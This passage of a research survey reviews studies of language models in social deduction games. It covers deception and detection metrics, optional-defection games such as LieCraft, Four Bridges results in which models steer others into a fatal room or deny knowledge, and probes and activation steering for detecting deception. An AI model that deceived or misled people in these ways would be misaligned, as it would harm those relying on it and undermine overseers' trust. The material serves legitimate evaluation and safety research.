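The model swaps that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used to compare teammates come closer to measuring teamwork directly. They call the average change in win rate from a swap the substitution index. Suppose that two copies of X win 60% of their games as werewolves, X and Y together win 50%, and two copies of Y win 30%. Replacing a Y with an X adds 20 points if the partner is Y and 10 if the partner is X, so the index is 15 points. This average doesn't show that X adds twice as much beside the weaker partner. The index is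 based on the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's earnings according to what each member adds.

The index weights every combination of models equally, however often it occurred. If the seats were filled independently at random, any one model would have filled all four villager seats in only about eight games, so the win rate for that combination is mostly noise. The report's formula also subtracts the win rate after the swap from the win rate before it, but the text treats a positive result as an improvement, so one of the two must have its sign reversed.

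An earlier attempt compared pairs of models. One pair beat another if both its members won and both members of the other pair lost. The top three pairs tied, and the researchers suggested that missing data might be partly responsible, since 368 of the 756 entries in the comparison table were empty. But 336 of those entries compare pairs that share a model, which can't both win and lose. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons were missing, so missing data is unlikely to be the main reason for the tie.

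An alternative is to score what each player does. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how often key players survived, how accurately players identified others' roles, and how often their votes succeeded. These measures barely differed between models, with survival at about 50% for most, accuracy at about 65% for all, and voting success close to 100%. Survival can also be misleading, because a Seer who dies after exposing a werewolf may have won the game for the village.

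Ratings can also mix up playing badly with failing to play at all. For two-player games, *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* estimates a model's reliability, meaning how well it avoids timeouts and repeated invalid moves, separately from its skill in games that end normally, and applies this method to about 38,000 matches in 30 games. The same separation would help in Secret Mafia, where half of the final-stage games contained an error, but it would not show which teammate deserves credit for a normal win.

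A closer test would replay a single debate many times with a different model in one seat and the other players unchanged, much as Duffy and colleagues replayed single phases of Diplomacy. The change in the vote would measure that model's effect on the others. Researchers would also have to vary the listeners, since some models are easier to convince than others.

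## Do winners win by lying well, reading others well, or something else?

A model may help its side win by lying convincingly, spotting liars, swaying votes or understanding what the other players want. It may also do so by following a good plan that involves no judgement of people. Several studies measure these abilities separately, mostly in Werewolf and similar games.

### Lying and catching lies

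Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, treat every public statement in an eight-player game of Werewolf as a separate test. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive. If it was, the speaker picks one of four kinds: leaving out relevant information (omission), twisting a true fact (distortion), diverting attention (misdirection) or inventing something (fabrication). Every other player privately judges the same statement and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Each player also keeps a running suspicion of every other player:

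new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old suspicion

A listener's suspicion rises from 0.3 to 0.72 after they rate the next statement 0.9. Deception production is the share of their own statements that speakers label deceptive, and deception detection is how well listeners' judgements match those labels.

In 100 games, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. Listeners judged 52% of statements correctly. When they called a statement deceptive, the speaker had also labeled it deceptive 72% of the time. Speakers gave that label to about 72% of the statements in the detection counts, so a listener who called statements deceptive at random would have been right about as often.

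The production score has a more basic problem, which is that speakers label their own statements. Villagers called 71% of their statements deceptive, almost as many as werewolves did (76%), although villagers have little to hide. Agarwal and colleagues say villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. These percentages come from a table of 324 statements, but they don't match the paper's summary, which gives 7,320 statements and a deception rate of 31% for werewolves.

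In Agarwal and colleagues' results, listeners flagged omissions more often than fabrications, although the paper concludes the opposite. On average, 58% of listeners flagged an omission, 51% an honest statement and 40% a fabrication. The last figure is uncertain because there were only 28 fabrications. At the end of the games, villagers suspected the Seer (54%) more than they suspected the werewolves (46%). That would be enough to explain why the werewolves won so often, even if they lied badly.

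The study began with the hypothesis that models improve faster at deception than at detection, which the Among Us ratings also seemed to support. But Agarwal and colleagues can't test it because they report one set of results for all the games and don't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

#### Do werewolves sound different?

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether lying changes how models talk in ways listeners could notice, using 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Each game had 12 players, including three ordinary werewolves and four ordinary villagers. The researchers compared only these two roles, because a Seer, for example, talks about investigations whether or not anyone is lying. If special roles were included, a lie detector could score well just by recognising what each role usually talks about. A simple text classifier told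 the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, and the werewolf side from the same villagers with 88.1%.

Werewolves used slightly more words of certainty than villagers, and also more words of uncertainty. They also seemed to use more emotional words, but the difference vanished when Cui and colleagues removed a single word from their list, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence".

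Human raters found clearer differences. Three people scored 392 utterances without knowing who had made them. They rated werewolves as more emotional, more focused on themselves and more eager to look trustworthy. The largest difference was in over-explaining, where werewolves scored 0.42 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3.

Five language models guessed a speaker's role from one utterance, after seeing two examples from each role. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One utterance is therefore weak evidence of a player's role, but players hear many in a game.

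In another experiment, six models wrote speeches for the same 200 moments, once as a villager and once as a werewolf told to talk like a villager. The werewolf versions contained more words expressing certainty. Because the preceding conversation was identical, this is good evidence that the assigned role changes how a model talks. However, Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was false or test whether these habits made werewolves lose more often. They also didn't compare the models with human players, who may show the same habits.

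### What players believe

A villager may vote for the wrong player because it suspects the wrong player, or because it doesn't act on a correct suspicion. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) presents a seven-player Mafia game in which researchers can distinguish these mistakes. After each public message, the software copies every living player's conversation and asks the copy who is mafia, how sure it is, and who suspects it. The original player never sees the questions or answers, so they can't directly influence its next move. The software can check the guesses against the true roles.

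The table shows results for players outside the mafia in two batches of games. The DeepSeek games were in Russian, and the batches differ in other ways too, so the results can't be used to rank the two models.

| Measure | DeepSeek, 30 games | GPT-4o-mini, 74 games |
|---|---|---|
| Living mafia members identified in round 2 | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Average confidence of the most confident role guesses | 89.6% | 86.5% |
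| Accuracy of those guesses | 61.4% | 49.0% |
| Votes for the player's own top suspect | 86.3% | 99.1% |

Both models usually voted for the player they suspected most. GPT-4o-mini did so in 452 of 456 votes, but it identified fewer than a third of the mafia members, so its villagers mainly needed more accurate suspicions. DeepSeek's villagers knew more, but about one in seven of their votes went against their own latest ranking of suspects.

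Players may also form good beliefs too late to help them win. In the first round of DeepSeek's games, villagers answered "unknown" to 91.6% of the questions about roles, which is sensible when they have almost no evidence. The figures for the second round cover only 20 of the 30 games, presumably because the other 10 had already ended.

Players also greatly overestimated how often others suspected them. In DeepSeek's games, they predicted suspicion 1,105 times, while the other players reported it 420 times. Such players may defend themselves when nobody has accused them, which could contribute to the over-explaining that Cui and colleagues' raters noticed. However, those raters noticed it more in werewolves, while Karpov and colleagues counted players on both sides.

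Karpov and colleagues checked whether their questions affected the games. The mafia won 84 of 120 games with questioning and 89 of 120 without, a difference that chance can easily explain. The answers were less dependable. When the researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same moment named different top suspects. All the disagreements came from introductions and nights. The 30 pairs from discussions and votes all agreed, but they came from only three moments.

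Players' beliefs can be much less accurate when they see little. *SocialGrid* (2026) puts five crewmates and two impostors in a simulated world, and gives the models full help with planning so that navigation doesn't decide the result. Without direct observations, crewmates trusted everyone about equally and voted correctly 32.8% of the time, about the same as the 33% expected from picking one of the other six players at random.

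#### Confidence at the moment of action

Overconfidence matters most when a player acts on it. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, studied this in a chess variant where each side can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. This is not a social deduction game because the players don't talk, but it does have hidden information, and the program records exactly which piece is royal.

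With each move, the model also stated how likely each enemy piece was to be the royal one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it gave the captured piece a more than 50% chance of being royal, and it was right in one of them.

Joshi measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the piece is royal and 0 if it isn't. A player who gives a non-royal piece a 90% chance of being royal is penalized 0.81, and one who gives it a 10% chance is penalized 0.01. The model averaged 0.145 on captures. Giving every enemy piece the same probability would have averaged 0.020, about a seventh of that.

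Captures are hard cases because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one. The model should have allowed for this, but it was far more confident than the evidence justified. Four other set-ups showed a weaker version of the pattern, but each had only 8 to 24 such captures. Joshi notes that a model with beliefs this poor can still win, presumably because capturing an ordinary piece is useful too.

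### Getting others to follow

A villager who has found a werewolf still needs other players' votes. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu had nine models play 90,720 games in which influence is easy to observe. Three of the four players receive the same secret word, and the impostor receives a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. The impostor's win rate ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%.

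Fu treated the votes as a network and measured how central each player was. Centrality had a correlation of about 0.87 with coalition efficiency, the study's measure of influence. Models that detected the impostor better also tended to get better results, but that correlation was weaker (0.61) and not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

The second result doesn't show that detection is unimportant, because the comparison between models has at most nine data points, despite the huge number of games. With nine models, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one. The usual test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for that many models, so Fu may have had detection scores for fewer models or used a different test.

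Another reason to be cautious about the first result is that centrality and coalition efficiency both seem to come from the same votes. A player who always joins the majority could score well on both without persuading anyone.

Fu also randomised the speaking order and found that speaking in the middle or late lowered an impostor's chances by about one percentage point, a small effect compared with the differences between models. Players who knew who their teammates were did worse than players who didn't, despite having more information.

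#### One vote, step by step

Karpov and colleagues describe a game that shows how influence can work. Six players were alive on the first day. Three ranked Alex as their top suspect and two ranked Gray first. After Logan, a mafia member, criticised Gray's account of the first night, four players ranked Gray first. Finley, the other mafia speaker, added to the criticism, and the number rose to five. All five voted against Gray, who was innocent.

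One of the five, Bailey, had moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects while still labelling Gray a villager with 75% confidence. It apparently followed the discussion without changing its mind about Gray's role. Gray made a similar mistake, voting for Bailey after labelling Bailey a villager and Logan mafia.

Karpov and colleagues selected this episode because opinion shifted sharply, so it may not be typical. They also tried to measure what a single speech can change. At each of 11 saved moments, they took a voter's original speech and 19 alternatives, and played the game to the end once from each. The villagers lost all 11 games that continued from the original speech and won 26 of the 209 that continued from an alternative.

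Chance, rather than better speeches, may have saved those 26 games. If the villagers had a 12% chance of winning whatever anyone said, they would lose all 11 original games about one time in four. Playing each version many times would show whether the speeches affected the outcome.

### Working out what others want

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without considering what each player wants. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) changes this by adding a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote to exile them, in which case everyone else loses. The game has ten players: six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester.

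The Jester tries to look suspicious. The werewolves know that a suspicious player other than their partner is either a villager or the Jester. Exiling a villager helps them a little, but exiling the Jester loses them the game at once, so a careful werewolf should steer votes away from the player who looks most suspicious.

Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, with the same model in every seat of a game. In half of the games, the Jester could read lessons the model had written after earlier games. The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, the villagers won 22 and the werewolves won 5. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 7 of 10 games without the lessons and in 6 of 10 with them. DeepSeek's werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 20% to 30% of games, and Llama's in 30% to 40%.

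With only ten games per condition, seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. But Mittal repeated the GPT-4.1 experiment with about 30 games per condition, assigning the roles at random instead of always making the same named player the Jester. The werewolves made the same mistake even more often, in 93% of games when the Jester had lessons to read.

Mittal also replaced the Jester with another villager, and GPT-4.1's villages won all 11 games, compared with 35% of games with a Jester. Villagers voting at random in a game of this size, with no special roles, would win about 30%. GPT-4.1 can therefore find its own werewolves well enough when the most suspicious player is usually guilty.

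Mittal concludes that the models follow suspicion without considering who benefits. This is plausible, especially since the prompts warned the villagers, the Doctor and the werewolves that a suspicious player might be the Jester. But the werewolves' votes may not have decided the first-day exiles, because nine players remain after one death at night and an exile needs five votes, which the villagers and the Doctor can supply themselves.

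A werewolf who refuses to vote with everyone else draws attention to itself. Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage by the werewolves, but the kill removes a player who could beat them.

In another test, DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts to see whether the Jester could be recognised. It identified the Jester's role correctly 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four roles. A werewolf knows its partner, so it can at least rule out that a suspicious stranger is a werewolf. It can avoid the trap without identifying the Jester, but it has to stop habitually voting for the top suspect.

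Winning as the Jester may not require much insight into motives either. DeepSeek's Jester wrote the most sophisticated lessons, such as to look like a werewolf without seeming to want to be caught, and its wins rose from 3 in 10 games to 7 in 10. GPT-4.1's Jester won 7 in 10 without lessons, against opponents who readily voted for anyone suspicious.

### Agreement with skilled human players

Song and colleagues collected more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf competition, and compared models with the most valuable player on the winning side. The models don't play the game themselves. In one test, a model sees what was public at a decisive moment and answers a question with nine options, one of which matches what that player did. In a second test, it votes and names the players it thinks are on the other side.

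Scoring a model by whether it makes the same choice as a human player avoids some problems with win rates, since a strong team can't raise a weak model's score. It also credits deliberate deception. If a human werewolf voted for a teammate to look innocent, a model that casts the same vote gets the point.

| Model | Speech questions correct | Same vote as the human | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
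| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.8% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

Reading people and voting like an expert are partly separate skills, at least as this test measures them. GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents, but four of the 15 models in the study matched the human's vote more often than it did. DeepSeek-R1 matched nearly two-thirds of the human's votes but identified fewer than half of the opponents.

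The results also differ from those of Foaster's tournament, where GPT-5 finished far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 may be better at exploiting the weaknesses of other language models than at imitating television players. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had an advantage because it helped write the questions and the wrong answers, although people checked them. A model may find it easier to reject wrong answers it wrote itself.

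Song and colleagues also count any choice that differs from the human player's as a mistake. The most valuable player on a winning team probably made good decisions, but another option might have worked as well, and nobody can replay the television game to find out.

Another experiment suggests that models respond to how players talk as well as to the evidence. When Song and colleagues replaced the speeches with neutral summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 improved their scores for votes and role guesses by about 7% relative to their original results. Persuasive wording may have been misleading them. But their scores on the speech questions fell by about 5%, and GPT-5 nano's decisions got slightly worse.

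Some expert decisions have little to do with reading people. In one sample question, an accused werewolf has to choose a plan for the pack. That game's rules let a werewolf reveal itself to end the day before anyone votes. The right answer is for a partner to do this, because the werewolves then have enough night kills left to win, which a player can work out mostly by counting.

### Winning without reading anyone

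A village can win through good organisation, as in the plan where the Doctor guards a Seer who has come forward. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) describes a strategy that needs even less information. The strategy is for The Traitors, a television game in which a few Traitors know each other and the other players, the Faithful, don't know who the Traitors are. As in Werewolf, the Traitors kill at night and everyone votes by day.

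The Faithful have no Seer, so random elimination is the natural baseline. But Traitors can agree to vote for the same person. If the Faithful vote at random, two or three Traitor votes may be enough to eliminate that person, and nobody can tell that the votes were coordinated.

Knight's rule fixes an order of players, such as alphabetical order. Everyone votes for the next living player on the list, so each player receives one vote and a random draw breaks the tie. The result is the same as a fair lottery, but any Traitor who votes differently is exposed immediately, and the others vote that person out the next day.

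Suppose two Traitors and five Faithful are alive. If one Traitor moves its vote, the new target has two votes and leaves the game. The Traitors kill another player overnight, and the three remaining Faithful then vote out the Traitor who broke the rule, so the Traitors have traded one of their own for one extra elimination.

With six players left, two of them Traitors, the threat no longer works. The Traitors can vote out one Faithful player and kill another that night, which leaves two players on each side. The Traitors then win before anyone can punish them. Knight's strategy therefore returns to random voting once the number of players is at most two more than twice the number of Traitors.

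The table shows the Faithful's chance of winning. In the last two columns, the Traitors coordinate their votes whenever it helps them.

| Players at the first vote | Traitors | Everyone votes at random | Faithful vote at random, Traitors coordinate | Knight's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 22.9% | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| 22 | 3 | 24.8% | 5.5% | 22.4% |
| 25 | 3 | 37.5% | 9.4% | 34.1% |
| 22 | 4 | 13.6% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

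The first row matches an eight-player Werewolf game without special roles after the first night's kill. The village's 23% baseline in that row assumes a fair lottery. If villagers vote separately at random and the werewolves coordinate, the baseline falls to about 10%. Knight's rule recovers half of that loss, and most of the loss in the larger television games.

Knight proves that, before the final rounds, no player can improve their chances by being the first to break the rule. With a single Traitor, the strategy is an equilibrium of the whole game, so nobody gains by departing from it. With two or more Traitors, the best way for the Faithful to play the final rounds is still unknown.

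The proof also assumes that players care about surviving to share the prize. In Kaggle's Werewolf, the prompt tells models to play for the team, so a werewolf might accept its own exile to help its partner. Knight checked such sacrifices in games of up to 25 players and five Traitors. The sacrifices helped the Traitors in only eight situations, by at most 1.9 percentage points.

No language models took part in this work. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), a short post about the result, leaves open whether anyone could persuade a table of players to adopt the rule. Copies of one model might agree to it more easily than people would, especially if the prompt suggested it.

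The rule would work under Kaggle's original rules, where a tied vote removes a random player, but not under its final rules, where a tie exiles nobody. There, a village that followed the rule would never exile a werewolf who also followed it.

These calculations give a baseline win rate that requires no social skill. In the seven-player case, a village could raise its chance of winning from 10% to 17% without judging any statements. An evaluator who looked only at the win rate might conclude that the model had become better at detecting lies.

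The same difficulty arises with people in the television results. The Traitors won 54 of the 89 seasons that one side won outright, or 61%. If everyone voted at random, they would win between 62.5% and 86.4% of the time, depending on the number of players. Knight suggests that the Faithful learn something from discussion. They may, but the calculation leaves out some of the show's rules, including the recruitment of new Traitors.

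Vote records would help separate the explanations in games between models. A village that follows Knight's rule votes by going down a list, whatever anyone has said, while one that reads people well names werewolves more often than chance, as GPT-5-mini's villagers did in He and colleagues' tournament.

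## Does deceiving well in a game predict deception outside it?

Winning as a werewolf, a role that requires lying, is evidence that a model can deceive, provided the villagers didn't lose through their own mistakes. Claims that the model is inclined to deceive, or will deceive its users, need different evidence. To test inclination, an evaluator has to put the model in a situation where it could also do well honestly. To predict whether it will deceive users, an evaluator has to observe models working for users or show that conduct in games correlates with conduct elsewhere.

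### The case for relevance and the case against

Google DeepMind's argument is mainly about ability. Kelly described Werewolf as a secure environment for testing how well a model manipulates others and spots manipulation, "without the stakes of real-world deployment". He also claimed that AI agents need the game's communication and negotiation skills to work with people, so he expects at least some of the skill to carry over.

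Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that Among Us requires deception to win, but they still consider it a good proxy for what agents might do in the real world when deception would help them reach a goal.

The case against such a prediction is that lying in these games wrongs nobody. The rules permit and reward it, every player knows this, and the prompt assigns the role. A Game Arena werewolf that confessed would be disobeying its instruction to play for its team. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "magic circle" from game studies for a space in which players suspend the ordinary social rules. A model that recognises such a space may act in ways there that it wouldn't elsewhere.

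This objection does little to weaken the claim that a model is able to deceive, because a model that can keep up an alibi under questioning has that skill whatever its reason for using it. The objection applies much more strongly to conclusions about whether a model is inclined to deceive, since a werewolf has to deceive to play the game. Several researchers have therefore built games in which deception is optional.

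### Letting the model choose its side

In LieCraft, five players play three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a Cooperator or a Defector, and the Defectors learn what everyone chose. In each of up to five rounds, the players pass around a shared hand of cards, and each plays one card that either helps or harms the mission. The game shuffles the played cards before revealing them, so nobody can be sure who played what. The players then talk and vote on whether to continue. At the end of the mission they may accuse somebody, but only the Cooperators' accusations count.

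Defectors earn a small bonus for choosing that side and a larger one for sabotage, which normally takes three harmful cards per Defector. They lose the larger bonus if most Cooperators accuse the same Defector. Harmful cards don't prove guilt, because even five Cooperators who play as well as they can have about a 9% chance of playing three in a mission through bad luck.

To weaken the magic circle, Olson and colleagues wrote ten cover stories for these rules. They include a fantasy quest, an insurer that denies fair claims, a parent who manipulates a child and police officers who abuse their authority. Twelve models, the newest from 2025, played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate.

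| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Parenting | Policing | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 99% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 75% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 100% | 19% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 20% |

Some models seem to set ordinary norms aside in a game. On average, the 12 models cooperated 60% of the time in the fantasy theme and 72% across all themes, and Qwen2.5 defected in most fantasy missions but rarely in the insurance ones. Gemma 3 27B did the opposite, cooperating in the fantasy quest and defecting when cast as a parent or a police officer. It would have looked far more trustworthy in a fantasy game than in a realistic one, so evaluators can't assume that models behave worse in games than outside them.

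Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically, hide their intentions and lie outright to pursue their goals, because every model sometimes chose to defect and then misled the others. This is a harsh reading of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior. More than 90% of its defections came in two themes, the fantasy quest and a reversed one in which the players are criminals and the hidden traitor appears to work for the police. In the other eight themes, it defected in about 0.5% of missions.

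The scoring also encouraged defection. Olson and colleagues chose rewards that they estimated would give a Defector 3 to 10 more points than a Cooperator, to make up for the risk of exposure. The player with the most points wins, so choosing to defect may show only that a model has understood the scoring. Yet under the same rules, Claude defected in 5% of missions and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%. Neither the scoring nor the rules' permission to lie can explain that gap. The models must differ in how they weigh points against the harm in the story. That is a kind of inclination, but Olson and colleagues measured it only with fictional victims.

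Another experiment by Olson and colleagues suggests that safety training affects these choices. They tested versions of the open models whose weights had been edited to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals, while Qwen and Llama changed less. The edited models were also worse at achieving their goals, so the edit made some models more inclined to deceive without making them better at it.

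### Misleading without lying outright

The claim that every model lies outright seems to conflict with *MINDGAMES*, which reports that some teams in the MindGames competition found their models reluctant to lie outright when the models played the mafia.

The two findings mostly agree once lying and misleading are counted separately. Olson and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the Defectors' successful deceptive speech into false statements, omissions, attempts to influence the others, and blame-shifting. False statements made up 9% of this speech for one DeepSeek model, 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for the other ten models. Some of the blame-shifting must also have been false, since a Defector knows who the other Defectors are, but the models rarely needed to invent facts.

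Impostors in Among Us behaved similarly. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, vague or evasive statements made up 93.4% of deception in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, while outright falsehoods made up 1.7% and 2.3%. The difference between winning and losing games could easily be due to chance. Players deceived more in games with more ejections, which suggests that they did so under pressure from votes.

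The edited models in LieCraft relied more on false statements and omissions than the originals did, so training probably contributes to the originals' caution. Vague statements are also hard to disprove, which probably contributes too, and games rarely force a player to choose between lying and confessing.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the board game Secret Hitler to test whether models lie. They gave each model an invented transcript of six rounds in which it is the hidden leader of the Fascist team. The other players demand that it reveal its side. A law in the game forbids lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it. All 38 models lied at least once, as did all six models tested in a version that changed the teams to Snails and Slugs.

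Lying "at least once" is a weak criterion because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies 20% of the time has a 36% chance of lying at least once in two trials and an over 99% chance in 30. The experiment therefore shows that nearly every model can lie outright when asked a direct question, but not how often each one would.

### What one sentence in the prompt can change

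*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a game that assigns nobody the role of liar. Four agents in a Minecraft world must each pick one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room is which, and the others don't know that anyone does. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to commit to a room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two who share one score 1 each, three or more score nothing, and an agent in the death room loses a point. The informed agent can earn the full 2 points by keeping quiet, or by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where.

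Each of eight models was the informed agent in 49 games. The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of all games, but the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, including staying silent while another agent heads for the death room, which was Grok 4.6's usual approach. Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. The deception relied on a false statement about a room or about what the agent knew in only one of the 392 games.

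Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying who, and changed nothing else. Six of the eight models became much more honest. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 mostly continued to deceive. The number of games with false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42.

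Casey and colleagues also told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, but this had much less effect than the first change. Only Claude Opus 5's rate moved substantially, from 100% to 76%. Most models therefore responded to the chance of being questioned but not to the harm they might cause. An honest answer in one version of the game is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

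The baseline prompt may also have encouraged concealment, because it told agents to maximise their scores and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the information is a rational strategy here, and that a model may be less reluctant to deceive others when it recognises a game. They still expect the results to matter elsewhere, because many real deployments also give agents a goal and private information without telling them to deceive.

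### Do lie detectors work across settings?

If lying in a game resembles lying elsewhere, a detector trained to recognise one should also recognise the other. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on activations from halfway through the 40 layers of Phi-4, a small open model. The training examples came from outside the game and included questions that a model answered after being told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then ran the probes on the Among Us turns that GPT-4o-mini had scored.

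They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probes trained on one of the datasets scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, although that dataset contained no examples from the game. The 0.94 for lying falls slightly short of the abstract's claim that the probes consistently exceed 95%.

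This is good evidence that Phi-4's activations have something in common when it plays a dishonest character and an impostor. But in both cases the model is acting on instructions. The probes failed on a set of true and false answers with no instruction to pretend, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso attribute to the model not trying to be dishonest there. The result doesn't show that either kind of acting resembles a model deceiving its user on its own initiative.

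The probes may also be detecting the impostor's role rather than deception. Because crewmates almost never lie, a detector that only recognised the role would score well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raise this possibility themselves. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of 6,464 Among Us statements that can separate the two explanations, because it includes impostors who say nothing false and crewmates who say something false. The researchers produced all 1,616 false crewmate statements by instructing the model to assert a specific falsehood.

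A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents that use software tools had an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. If one case in a hundred were deceptive and the same rates held, only about 22% of the alarms at the 2% setting would be correct.

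#### Changing the activations

Researchers can also test for a common cause by changing a model's activations and comparing the effects inside and outside a game. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of Qwen3.6-27B in a direction associated with honesty. The model's score on MASK, a benchmark in which models are pressed to lie outside any game, rose from 63.2% to 76.0–78.8%, depending on the method. When they steered both impostors in Among Us the same way, the crew won far more games.

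Casey and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the steering study, applied one of these methods to the same model in Four Bridges. The model deceived the others in 86% of games without steering and in none at the strongest setting. Training the model to be honest reduced deception to 6%.

These experiments are the best evidence that a model's conduct in a game and its honesty outside it have a common cause within the model, since one intervention changed both. They don't show that a model that deceives more than its rivals in a game will also deceive users more. Earlier attempts at steering failed. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso adjusted features that an automatic labelling system had linked to honesty or deception in Llama 3.3 70B, but the impostors either played as before or began to hallucinate. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 such features in the same model, and it still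 lied about its team. Most features labelled as related to deception also stayed inactive while models lied, so the labels are a poor guide to what a model is doing.

### Is a peaceful loser honest?

A model that refuses to betray anyone and loses, as Claude did in Every's Diplomacy league, may be honest, may play badly or may have misunderstood the goal. The result alone isn't enough to tell which, but evidence from other games can help.

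The Qwen model in Four Bridges is a clear example of an honest model that loses, because the researchers made it honest by steering it. It ended up alone in a food room in 80% of games without steering and in 27% at the strongest setting. Casey and colleagues found no sign that steering had damaged its play. Part of the drop occurred because the other agents believed its warnings and could reach a food room before it did.

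Olson and colleagues found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled to play LieCraft and sometimes announced that they were Defectors. An evaluator who counted only successful deceptions would mistake this inability for honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to defect least often, but it had the highest overall rating and won nearly half of its games as a Defector, so it probably cooperated by choice rather than because it couldn't deceive. If it played 30 games per theme, it defected in only about 50 missions, and its success rate as a Defector has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points.

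Evaluators can reduce misunderstandings by stating the goal. In Game Arena's poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told models to maximise their expected winnings. Without that instruction, they argue, a model could reasonably decide to protect its money or to play entertainingly. A model that stays peaceful after such an instruction is less likely to have misunderstood the goal and more likely to be honest or weak. Giving it a role that requires lying would help distinguish honesty from weakness, because a weak player would do badly there as well.

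Evaluators can't assume that a company's new models will be as peaceful as its earlier ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most cooperative model in LieCraft, while two later Claude models deceived the other players in every baseline game of Four Bridges. The games and the definitions of deception differ, so this doesn't prove that newer Claude models are less honest.

### Does the skill carry over?

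A model that deceives well in Werewolf might also do well in other games with hidden information. Game Arena provides a way to check this, because the same eight models played Werewolf, chess and heads-up poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measure poker results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won or lost per 100 hands, over about 180,000 hands for each model.

| Model | Place in Werewolf | Chess Elo | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands |
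|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 1297 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 189 | +12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 6 | 632 | −19.2 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 525 | −94.9 |

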